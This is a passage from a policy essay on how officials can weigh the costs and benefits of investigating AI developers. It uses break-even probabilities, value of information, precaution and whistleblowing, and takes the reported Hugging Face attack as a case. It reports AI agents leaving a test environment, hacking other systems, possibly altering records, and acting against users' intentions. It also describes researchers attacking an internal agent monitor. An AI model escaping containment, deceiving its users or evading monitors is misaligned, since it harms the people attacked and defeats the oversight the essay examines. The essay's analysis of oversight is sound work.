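The break-even probability is the value of p that makes the two sides equal, or C / (e × L).

A cost of $50 million is a high estimate, roughly enough to cover an expensive legal bill, the time of engineers and government specialists, and the risk that someone steals the files. Nobody has measured e, the amount by which an investigation reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the table assumes 5%, or 0.5% for a less effective inquiry.

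| Loss if the catastrophe happens | Break-even probability if the inquiry removes 5% of the risk | If it removes 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | Never worthwhile |
| $10 billion | 10% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 1% | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 1% |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The property damage threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophe is $1 billion. If the loss were that size, a $50 million inquiry would break even only if disaster were certain, so an official who fears nothing worse needs a cheaper inquiry. A $9 million inquiry would break even at a probability of 18%, which is still high. If the loss were $1 trillion, the $50 million inquiry would break even at a probability of only 0.1%.

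American agencies already use this method when they can't put a number on a rule's benefits. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends it and tries to make it more disciplined. He is a law professor who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. One of his examples is a Justice Department rule on wheelchair access to toilets. For rooms with outward-opening doors, the costs exceeded the measurable benefits by about $32.6 million a year. The department expected disabled people to use the improved rooms 677 million times a year, so the rule was worthwhile if each use brought at least just under five cents' worth of safety, independence and dignity. Hardly anyone would dispute that a use is worth that much, but for rooms with inward-opening doors the figure was about $2.20, which is easier to dispute.

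The Justice Department could do this because it had an estimate of how often people would use the rooms. In another of Sunstein's examples, a simplified version of real practice, an agency wants to spend $900 million on airport scanners but can't estimate the benefits. It reasons that a single terrorist attack could cost far more than $900 million. That isn't enough, because if an attack would cost $90 billion, the scanners must reduce the chance of one by at least a percentage point to justify their cost. People who argue that an AI catastrophe would cost trillions and a subpoena only millions make the same mistake, because they leave out both p and e.

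Sunstein advises an agency to look for an upper or lower limit on a rule's benefits, or for a similar case that someone has already valued. If it finds neither, it should at least state what would have to be true for the rule to be worthwhile. An attorney general could write that an inquiry makes sense if there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar disaster and the inquiry would reduce that chance by a twentieth. This gives critics two specific claims to dispute, though it doesn't prove that the inquiry is justified.

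### Why the largest losses decide the answer

Suppose an official thinks a developer's research carries a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster, a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion disaster and a 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected losses are $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, for a total of $1.11 billion. An inquiry that reduced the total by 5% would be worth $55.5 million, slightly more than it cost.

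The least likely disaster accounts for 90% of that benefit. If its true probability is one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the inquiry is worth only $10.5 million and the official shouldn't open it. Officials could not tell from the evidence available in 2026 which of those probabilities was right. Better information about the smaller disasters would hardly help, because they account for so little of the benefit.

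Regulators have a better idea of the worst outcome for most products than for AI. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a new drug that might damage the liver. Doctors know how to recognise liver damage and what it costs to treat, so regulators mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. Officials can't do the same for AI disasters that nobody has imagined yet, and giving those disasters a lot of weight could justify almost any inquiry.

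In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that officials will weigh a small chance of disaster well. He points out that the most likely level of harm may be far below the break-even point while a small chance remains that the harm will be far above it. An official who asks only whether the harm will probably exceed the break-even point would then wrongly reject the rule. He writes that agencies have been poor at imagining unlikely disasters and did not anticipate that terrorists would fly airliners into buildings or that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown. Officials who approve similar projects for years without an accident also tend to treat a small risk as no risk.

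These biases lead officials to underestimate disasters. After a frightening incident, officials may well overestimate them, and the break-even rule doesn't prevent either mistake. Consulting a wide range of outside experts, as Farber suggests, would at least keep one office from relying on its own guesses, although in surveys AI experts disagree most about these extreme cases.

The share of the risk that an inquiry removes also varies by disaster. Reading a company's security logs might well prevent another break-in by its agents but would do much less about a future model that hides its behaviour from everyone. If the inquiry in the example removed 5% of the two smaller risks and none of the largest, it would be worth $5.5 million. Officials should therefore estimate p, e and L separately for each kind of disaster and add up the results. Multiplying the loss from the worst disaster by the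 inquiry's effect on the mildest one would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

### What an inquiry is worth if it could lead to a restriction

An investigation prevents little harm unless someone acts on what it finds. The company might fix a fault voluntarily, or officials might impose a restriction they otherwise would not have. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making such a choice.

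Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and a restriction would remove the risk at a cost of $3 billion. There is a 10% chance that the developer's safeguards have a grave fault. With the fault, the risk of catastrophe is 8.2%, and without it the risk is 0.2%. The overall risk is therefore:

0.10 × 8.2% + 0.90 × 0.2% = 1%

The expected loss is $1 billion, so imposing a $3 billion restriction to prevent it would be a mistake. But if officials knew the fault was there, the expected loss would be $8.2 billion, and the same restriction would produce a net gain of $5.2 billion.

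Now suppose an inquiry would find the fault half the time if it existed and would never report one that didn't. The chance of finding a fault is 10% × 50%, or 5%, so the inquiry is worth 5% of $5.2 billion, or $260 million. Subtracting its $50 million cost leaves a net gain of $210 million. The inquiry is well worth opening even though officials will most likely find nothing and their initial evidence is too weak to justify a restriction.

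The break-even rule gives the same result. The inquiry cuts a 1% risk by 0.41 percentage points, so e is 41% and the expected benefit is $410 million. It also has a 5% chance of imposing a $3 billion restriction, for an expected cost of $150 million. Subtracting that cost from the benefit leaves $260 million. An official who did not subtract it would overstate the inquiry's value by more than half.

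False alarms quickly reduce the value of investigating. Suppose investigators report a grave fault 5% of the time when the safeguards are sound. Each false alarm leads to a $3 billion restriction that prevents only $200 million in expected harm, a net loss of $2.8 billion. Since the safeguards have a 90% chance of being sound, the chance of a false alarm is 90% × 5%, or 4.5%, and its expected cost is $126 million.

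| False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is genuine | Value of the inquiry, before its own cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $260 million |
| 5% | 53% | $134 million |
| 10% | 36% | $8 million |
| 20% | 22% | Zero if officials ignore alarms, or a loss of $244 million if they act on them |

Once the false-alarm rate passes about 8%, the inquiry is worth less than the $50 million it costs. Above about 10%, officials would do better to ignore an alarm than to impose the restriction, in which case they have no reason to pay for the inquiry. In practice, they might find an alarm hard to ignore, because an attorney general who has announced a grave fault in an AI company's safeguards will face pressure to act on it, even if the finding is more likely to be wrong than right. It may therefore be worth spending more on investigators who can tell a real fault from a harmless one.

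An inquiry, however accurate, is useful only if it could change the decision. If the restriction cost $10 billion, officials should reject it even after finding the fault, since the expected loss would be only $8.2 billion. If it cost $500 million, they should impose it without waiting for an inquiry. They should keep it even if this inquiry found nothing, because the inquiry misses half of all faults and the expected loss would still be about $620 million. A reassuring result would justify lifting the restriction only if the investigators were better at finding faults. Before opening an inquiry, officials should be able to name a finding that would change their decision.

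The longer an inquiry takes, the less it is worth. If the risk is spread evenly over two years and the inquiry takes one, half the risk has passed before officials can act. Finding the fault would then let them prevent an expected loss of $4.1 billion. If the restriction still cost $3 billion, the net saving would be $1.1 billion. The inquiry would be worth 5% of that, or $55 million, barely more than the inquiry would cost.

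These figures are invented, and a real official would not know that the risk was 8.2% with the fault and 0.2% without it. But the example shows which facts to look for. An inquiry is valuable when the dangerous and safe cases differ greatly, or when the cost of a restriction lies between the two expected losses.

### Rules for officials who distrust the numbers

The calculations so far use expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. This is difficult when the probability is very uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a restriction would cost $3 billion, and credible estimates of the risk run from 0.01% to 10%. The expected loss then ranges from $10 million to $10 billion, so the restriction might cost far more than it is worth or far less.

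Maximin avoids the problem by ignoring probabilities. Under this rule, an official compares the worst outcome of each action and chooses the least bad. The worst outcome of restricting is a $3 billion cost, and the worst outcome of doing nothing is a $100 billion disaster, so the official should restrict. The answer would be the same even if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion, so few people would want a government to follow maximin consistently.

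Maximin doesn't support an investigation either. In the worst case, the inquiry finds nothing and the disaster happens anyway, for a total cost of $100.05 billion, slightly more than the worst case of doing nothing. The worst case is therefore the wrong argument for a subpoena, because an inquiry is valuable for making a disaster less likely, a benefit that maximin doesn't count.

Farber describes a compromise for officials who have several plausible estimates and don't know which is right. They calculate the result under the most pessimistic estimate and the most optimistic one, then take a weighted average. In the example above, officials would impose the restriction if they put more than about 30% of the weight on the pessimistic estimate. A weight of 10% would be enough to justify a $50 million inquiry that removed 5% of the risk, so a fairly optimistic official could support the inquiry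 and oppose the restriction. The weight reflects how cautious the official wants to be, and evidence can't determine it.

The precautionary principle is the best-known alternative to cost-benefit analysis, but people use the name for very different rules. Under the weak form, a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers this quite sensible. The weak form would easily permit an investigation, but an official who accepts it still has to decide when a precaution is worth taking.

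The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to cause significant harm, and puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects it because every choice creates risks, including the choice to regulate. He argues that the strong principle, applied consistently, means "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". For example, halting AI research might prevent a disaster but might also delay a cure for a disease, so the principle would forbid both halting the research and allowing it.

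Sunstein nevertheless makes an exception for the worst disasters, and *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for taking precautions against them. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that impose burdens now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign a probability at all. Only the third is a reason to use a rule other than expected value, because the first two just warn officials against miscalculating it or ignoring the result.

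Opponents of AI regulation cite Sunstein, so the limits of his position matter. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, discusses the legal scholar McGinnis, who thinks the case against regulating AI for existential risks now is overwhelming. The paper replies that Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety when the danger may be catastrophic and nobody can calculate its likelihood. He asks officials to choose the least costly measure that achieves the goal, which is a weaker requirement than proving that the benefits exceed the costs. Under this rule, officials should not halt a company's testing if an inquiry and a repair would provide the same protection at lower cost.

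*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) suggests that officials who don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is should accept some burden now to keep the "option" of preventing it later. An investigation resembles this kind of option because it imposes a relatively small burden now and may let officials act in time. An order to preserve records imposes an even smaller one. But the argument fails if officials would have no legal power to act on the findings, or if the disaster would happen before they could act.

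### Weitzman's argument about extreme tails

The economist Martin Weitzman thought that for some dangers the most extreme outcomes could dominate the calculation. He calls this result the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His main example is global warming, but he lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible disasters to which the theorem might apply.

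The argument depends on the tail of a probability distribution, the part covering rare and extreme outcomes. As outcomes become more extreme, their probability falls very fast in a thin tail, such as a bell curve's, and much more slowly in a fat tail. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compares the two for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of greenhouse gases. He sets both curves to give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

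| Warming of at least | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

The curves give similar probabilities for moderate warming, but their probabilities for 10°C of warming differ by a factor of 20,000. Ordinary observations can't show which curve is right, because they come almost entirely from the middle of the distribution.

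As people become poorer, each further loss hurts them more, and Weitzman also assumes that the harm grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. If the tail is fat enough, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks. Including ever more extreme outcomes then raises the expected loss without limit, so a standard cost-benefit analysis can't produce an answer.

To get an answer, Weitzman limits the loss by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation. The answer then depends on that value, which nobody knows. In one of his examples, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. He admits that he doesn't know how to apply the theorem, and asks whether it would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally. But he objects to treating a small, uncertain probability as exactly zero, and wants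 analysts who leave out the extreme outcomes to explain why.

Nordhaus (2010), another leading climate economist, replies in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem requires very strong assumptions. If the harm grew without limit, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it would hit the Earth. He thinks it is more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

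He also doubts that the tail is fat enough. He uses ice-core records to derive an upper limit of about 12°C for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, which rules out an infinite expected loss. He also looks at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe declines were surprisingly common, but the worst were too rare to produce Weitzman's result unless people are more averse to risk than economists normally observe.

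Nordhaus's evidence is less helpful for AI. No physical record like the ice cores can put an upper limit on estimates of the damage from a machine nobody has built, and past wars and depressions may be a poor guide to it. Weitzman worried less about asteroids because astronomers know how often they strike, and less about genetically modified crops because nature has already tested countless combinations of genes. AI has no comparable record, so by his standard it is probably closer to climate change than to asteroids.

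Nordhaus's best point for an official is that the theorem doesn't include the effect of any policy, so even if the expected loss is infinite, a particular action might not reduce it. If an asteroid were too large to deflect, the size of the disaster would have no bearing on how much to spend trying to deflect it. The same is true of an AI catastrophe that an inquiry could do nothing to prevent. Weitzman gives officials good reason to take the extreme cases seriously, but they still need an estimate of e.

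### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Putting a dollar value on human extinction makes almost any precaution look worthwhile. In 2014, American agencies valued a statistical life at about $9 million, based on how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Multiplying this by eight billion people gives $72 quadrillion. A $50 million inquiry that removed 5% of the risk would break even if the probability of extinction were one in 72 million. Farber warns against treating the $9 million as the price of a certain death, so this is only a rough illustration. But even if the total were a thousand times lower, the inquiry would break even at a probability of one in 72,000.

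*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the existential risk from AI, even if the probability were at the very bottom of the range given by AI experts.

Philosophers call the underlying problem Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But the stranger can always promise more, and if Pascal's doubts don't grow as fast as the promise, a large enough reward will give handing over the wallet the higher expected value. Anyone willing to tell a big enough lie can therefore exploit a person who decides by expected value. An activist, or a company that wants its rival investigated, could exploit an official in the same way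 by describing a worse disaster.

At such low probabilities, officials can't tell whether an inquiry helps, because nobody can estimate the risks precisely enough to compare them. Removing 5% of a one-in-72-million risk of extinction lowers the risk by about one in 1.4 billion. An inquiry that achieved this would still do more harm than good if it also had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, perhaps because someone stole dangerous files from the agency.

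The tiny number can also be e instead of p, which makes it harder to notice. Suppose a developer has a 0.04% chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. That figure isn't absurdly small, and it is roughly what one expert survey implies. At $9 million per life, the expected loss is about $2.9 trillion a year, so an inquiry would pay for itself by removing one part in 58,000 of the risk. There is no way to check that an inquiry achieves even this much, though an official might feel safe assuming that any inquiry would. A badly run one could just as easily increase the risk by the same amount.

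The best protection against letting the size of a disaster justify any inquiry is to require separate evidence of its probability. An official can also cap the assumed loss at $1 trillion and check whether the inquiry is still worthwhile. If it is, the case for it doesn't depend on human extinction. An inquiry into agents that have repeatedly broken into other companies' computers could probably pass this test, because investigators have a known failure to study and a reasonable chance of fixing it. An inquiry into a small company would probably fail if it were based on the idea that any AI might someday kill everyone.

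Pascal's mugging is therefore a serious objection to some investigations as well as to restrictions. It is a much stronger objection to restrictions because they cost more and their justification relies on the same doubtful numbers. A $3 billion restriction that eliminated the risk of a $1 trillion disaster would be worth its cost only if the disaster otherwise had at least a 0.3% chance of happening. That is three times the threshold for a $50 million inquiry that removed only a twentieth of the risk.

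### When caution also costs lives

McGinnis argues that AI regulation will hold back progress that delivers "extraordinary benefits". If some of those benefits are medical, delaying them can kill people just as a disaster can, and in both cases no one can identify the victims in advance. An official who counts deaths from a possible catastrophe must also count deaths from the delay.

If the $3 billion restriction also delayed by a year a medical system that would save 1,000 lives annually, the delay would cost another $9 billion, at $9 million per life. The total cost of $12 billion would exceed the $8.2 billion expected loss revealed by finding a grave fault in the earlier example, so the restriction would no longer be worthwhile even after that discovery.

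An ordinary investigation would barely slow the same work. If it took up 0.08% of a large developer's staff time for a year and slowed medical progress in proportion, the expected loss would be about 0.8 of a life, or $7 million. Adding this to the $50 million cost would raise the break-even probability for a $1 trillion disaster from 0.1% to about 0.11%. The loss would be much greater if the investigation frightened managers into abandoning the medical system.

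Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction between rules about process and rules about what a company may deploy. They think that requiring developers to register large models with the government has little downside, while a ban on deploying certain models in certain ways needs a careful cost-benefit analysis. Their argument supports a less demanding test for measures that let research continue, but it doesn't show that every subpoena is harmless, because registration burdens a company much less than a compulsory search of its internal messages.

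Precaution is also hard to apply when a mistake in either direction is permanent. Weitzman noted that a buildup of greenhouse gases may prove hugely expensive and irreversible, but so may spending on clean technology that turns out to be unnecessary. Officials overseeing AI face the same problem because a developer can't take back every copy of a dangerous model it publishes, and patients can't get back a year lost when a government halts useful research. Waiting to learn more is attractive in such cases because officials can still choose either course later, and an investigation helps them learn more while they wait.

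The weakness of this approach is that the research continues during the inquiry. If officials have good evidence that a disaster could happen within weeks, a six-month inquiry would finish too late to prevent it, and they would have to decide whether to restrict the research using the evidence they already had. They could limit the damage from a mistake by stopping only the most dangerous test and reviewing the decision as soon as the first records arrive.

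## Choosing the form and scope of an investigation

Officials should choose a form of investigation that suits the AI disaster they fear. They have to test a model to find out whether it can help someone make a pathogen, but they need other evidence, such as the company's emails, to find out whether managers ignored an alarm. A heavier investigation is sometimes slower and less informative than a lighter one.

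### Five forms of investigation

| Form | Time needed | What it is best at discovering | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary questions | Two or three weeks | The company's own account | Whatever the company leaves out |
| Compulsory study of the industry | One to four years | Whether several developers share a weakness | Changes since the companies answered |
| Demand to one company | Weeks to months | What staff knew and did | Anything nobody recorded |
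| Testing by a government institute | Weeks | What a model can do and whether its safeguards hold | Management decisions, and models the company withholds |
| Evaluators inside the company | Months or longer | How training and safety decisions work from day to day | Whatever the agreement excludes |

Two US senators sent OpenAI questions about the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. Josh Hawley asked 16 and wanted answers by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Richard Blumenthal wrote separately on 9 September and gave the company 15 days, midian182 reports in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Such letters are a poor way to discover something a company wants to hide, but they can commit it to an account that investigators later compare with its records. Asking when staff first learned that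 agents had left the test environment is more useful than asking whether the company takes safety seriously.

A compulsory study of the whole industry can show whether a danger is specific to one developer, but it is slow. The FTC took a year to report on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and nearly four years on social media and video streaming. A voluntary study can be much faster. In February 2026, METR began examining agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR published its study in May and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

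A voluntary study covers only the companies that agree to take part, whereas the FTC can include reluctant ones. Either kind of study goes out of date. METR's assessment covered the month ending 16 March, but the activities that led to the Hugging Face attack began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

A demand to one company is the best way to find out who knew about a failure and what they did. In OpenAI's case, officials could also ask how its directors kept the promise they made when the company restructured, to consider only its mission when making safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, regards this promise as the most important of 20 concessions. The minutes of a decision to resume risky tests would be good evidence of whether the directors kept it.

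Documents can't show what the agents would have done with a better opportunity. The Decoder reports that METR therefore wants investigators to run the models in similar situations, search the training data for earlier misbehaviour and interview staff. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. American officials can compel documents, answers and testimony, but they would probably need the company's cooperation for such experiments.

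Government testing is better suited to the risk that AI will help people make weapons, because officials can't wait for a small biological attack to serve as a warning. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week, using tools the public didn't have, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), an unofficial summary of a company update. Weekly tests let a developer fix a weakness and have the fix checked soon afterwards. But OpenAI agreed to this testing voluntarily, and testers can't evaluate models that developers don't give them.

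Inspectors could look for hidden models by examining data centres. Belfield describes a proposal in which auditors would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with a training run that the company hadn't declared. The auditors wouldn't learn what the chip was computing, so they could detect a secret run without knowing whether it was dangerous.

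### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its risk staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can insist on removing information in a few predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

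Evaluators with this access could notice a danger that develops slowly, such as training that gradually rewards agents for getting round rules. Even in a three-week visit, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. One METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year.

However, six evaluators can't watch everything at Anthropic, which has nearly 900 employees for each of them. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, predicts in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the evaluators will spend most of their capacity keeping up with the material. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank's resident examiners work for a government that can order the bank to change its practices,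 while METR can only publish what it finds.

OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November, the day California sued it, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of the choice of evaluators but thinks their access falls far short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish its results on models OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what an attorney general would probably most want to know.

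Anthropic and OpenAI had argued with the evaluators over publication for weeks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes anonymous sources who said that in early October both companies wanted strict control over what the evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve whole reports. The companies have a real interest in stopping evaluators from taking secrets to competitors, but an outsider may need those secrets to judge the risk. Officials should treat the evaluators' reports as a good source of questions rather than a substitute for their own inquiry, and ask the company for anything important that it removed.

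### Writing a demand that officials can close

Before drafting a demand, officials should be able to say in a sentence or two what the AI would do, which safeguard would have to fail, and who would be hurt. These details help them decide which records matter, whereas a general claim that AI could be catastrophic does not. For example, if the concern is that test agents could reach the internet through a shared software store, and that staff might not stop them before they attacked a hospital, the relevant records include network logs, alerts and the messages that staff sent about them.

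An official should ask for the records of a particular decision, which is more useful than asking whether the company followed its own safety plan. Stelling and colleagues gave twelve developers' plans a median score of 18%, and the highest score was 34%. Most developers wrote that they "may consider" significant actions such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". A company with a plan like that could truthfully say it had complied whatever it did.

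Officials should request records that could reassure them as well as alarm them, including uneventful test runs and alerts that staff handled well, along with the failures. They should also control how the records are selected. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196 from a broader search for agents that had used the message board, and the investigators significantly expanded and revised their report.

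The demand should also set a date for officials to review the inquiry, and they should decide beforehand which findings would close it. Otherwise they can keep asking for more documents without ever having to admit that the fear was unfounded. Publishing the closing conditions would let outsiders check that officials kept to them, but might help a dishonest company shape its answers. Officials could instead leave a sealed copy with a judge or an independent inspector and publish it when the inquiry closes.

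### An example: a suspected containment failure

Suppose a small business reports strange traffic from a developer's computers. The developer has run 40,000 cyber tests in the past six weeks and insists that its test environment was sealed. Officials suspect that agents got out through a shared store of software packages.

Officials first order the developer to preserve its records, which is urgent because AI agents may be able to alter them. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator-level access to the system that held the Hugging Face attackers' message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think the agents probably didn't change the messages but can't rule it out. Officials should therefore ask for logs kept somewhere the agents couldn't reach.

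| Question | Records | Reassuring finding | Worrying finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did agents get out? | Network logs for all 40,000 runs | Connections only to approved addresses | Connections nobody can explain |
| How did they behave? | 3,000 runs chosen at random, and every run that used the store in an unusual way | A few failed attempts | Agents sharing a route that works |
| Did staff respond? | Alerts, messages about them, and decisions to continue | Staff stopped the runs within hours | Staff saw the alerts and carried on |
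| Is the route closed? | Repair records and a three-week outside test | Testers can't get out | Testers get out |

The random sample of 3,000 runs wouldn't be enough alone. Even if none of them contained an escape, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1%, or about 40 escapes among the 40,000 runs, so officials also need network logs for every run.

The period an investigation covers also limits what it can find. OpenAI restricted the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the earliest warnings and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. In the example, the demand should go back to the day agents first received access to the software store, even if that was before the six weeks of tests.

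Officials might require the logs within 10 days and everything else within 30, and set the review for day 60, when the outside test should be finished. If all four findings are reassuring, they close the inquiry and announce it. If agents escaped but staff stopped them quickly and repaired the fault, officials can also close the inquiry after warning other developers about the weakness. If staff ignored alerts while assuring customers that the environment was sealed, officials send the file to lawyers who bring deception cases.

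If the developer can't produce usable logs, officials could allow one 30-day extension to look for them. If none turn up, officials could treat their absence as a finding, because a company that can't tell whether its agents escaped has a containment problem even if none did.

### Whether companies will stop writing things down

A company that records a danger creates evidence for anyone who later sues it, and California has already used OpenAI's warnings, incident count and research against the company. If other developers respond by recording and publishing less, officials may win one case and then lack the information they need to prevent the next disaster.

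Companies had this incentive long before AI. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide's warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a case about a car whose fuel tank caught fire after a collision, as a precedent in which internal messages about risk helped the plaintiff win.

There is still little evidence that the 2026 investigations have had this effect, and OpenAI kept publishing during California's. Some of the pressure on employees may also come from the companies. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one says his former colleagues are afraid to speak.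 OpenAI disputes this. If the researchers are right, employees would keep quiet even if prosecutors promised complete leniency.

**Protected reporting.** In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Another airline's crew had nearly hit the same high ground a few weeks earlier, but that airline warned only its own pilots. The US government then created a confidential reporting system and put NASA in charge of it because pilots distrusted the Federal Aviation Administration, which could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

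Aviation workers have filed about two million reports, so the protection evidently makes people willing to report. The number of crashes the reports have prevented is harder to estimate, because aircraft and air traffic control improved over the same years. The system would need changes for AI. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that a description of an incident might identify the company. And if reporting gave a company immunity, it could run a reckless test and then report it to escape punishment.

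A better approach would protect the report without shielding the conduct it describes. American law does something like this for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains that the board determines the probable causes of accidents and recommends improvements. Lawyers can't use its conclusions in a suit for damages, although they can generally use the facts its investigators collect. Its investigators also look beyond whoever made the last mistake. The board's chair, in remarks published by NTSB (2026), calls human error a symptom of "deeper, underlying systemic failures". An investigator who took that view would ask why OpenAI's staff thought it was safe to let a suspicious test continue, as well as who made the decision.

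Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want Congress to create a similar body for AI. Their proposal, described in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, would let it compel documents and testimony, but only after a clear trigger and only about that incident. These limits would suit escaped agents better than a danger that gives no warning before the disaster. The body might also face political pressure. President Trump has dismissed an NTSB member and members of several other independent agencies, and Fortune (2026) describes such dismissals as extremely unusual before 2025.

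**Whistleblower protection** can help officials learn what a company has decided not to report. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In health care, where an employee can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly. These results suggest that rewards encourage employees to speak up, and that without rewards they have much to lose by doing so. California's SB 53 protects AI employees from retaliation but doesn't offer them a share of any penalty, which may not be enough to persuade someone who stands to lose valuable stock.

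**Mandatory disclosure** makes it an offence not to report, so a company can't avoid trouble just by writing less down. It can also improve behaviour. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found that when large water suppliers in Massachusetts had to send customers an annual report on contaminants, violations fell by 30% to 44%. But water suppliers use standard tests and must meet numerical limits, while AI developers still decide much of what counts as an incident. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a defendant's safety records with those of its competitors, so that a company with unusually thin records would look careless. Their argument is based on incentives, and they haven't measured the proposal's effect.

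Officials could combine mandatory disclosure, legal protection and whistleblowing. Companies would have to disclose basic facts, such as what happened and under which test conditions, because these are easy to specify and a false answer is easy to punish. Legal protection would cover their analysis of why it happened, which is much more useful when people write it frankly. Whistleblowers could reveal what companies left out of either. Attorneys general can also encourage prompt reporting without a new law, by promising lower penalties for it and keeping that promise.

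### Dangerous findings and scarce experts

Investigators can often examine dangerous material at the company, copy only what they need to support a conclusion, and put the details in a restricted annex to a public report. Testers have a similar problem, because a list of questions about making pathogens is itself hazardous. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which helps prevent a developer from training its model to pass the test.

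Outside experts can be targets too. Attackers stole a key that the nonprofit METR used for public models, and they later probed its computer systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An agency should check an evaluator's security before hiring it.

Most agencies will need to hire an outside investigator. Arnold and Llerena argue that no American agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate the technical side of the Hugging Face attack. METR has the expertise, and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it takes part in much of the important outside work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a mistake in its methods could affect what officials believe about both companies. METR also needs good relations with the developers it examines. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000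 worth of free access to the company's models.

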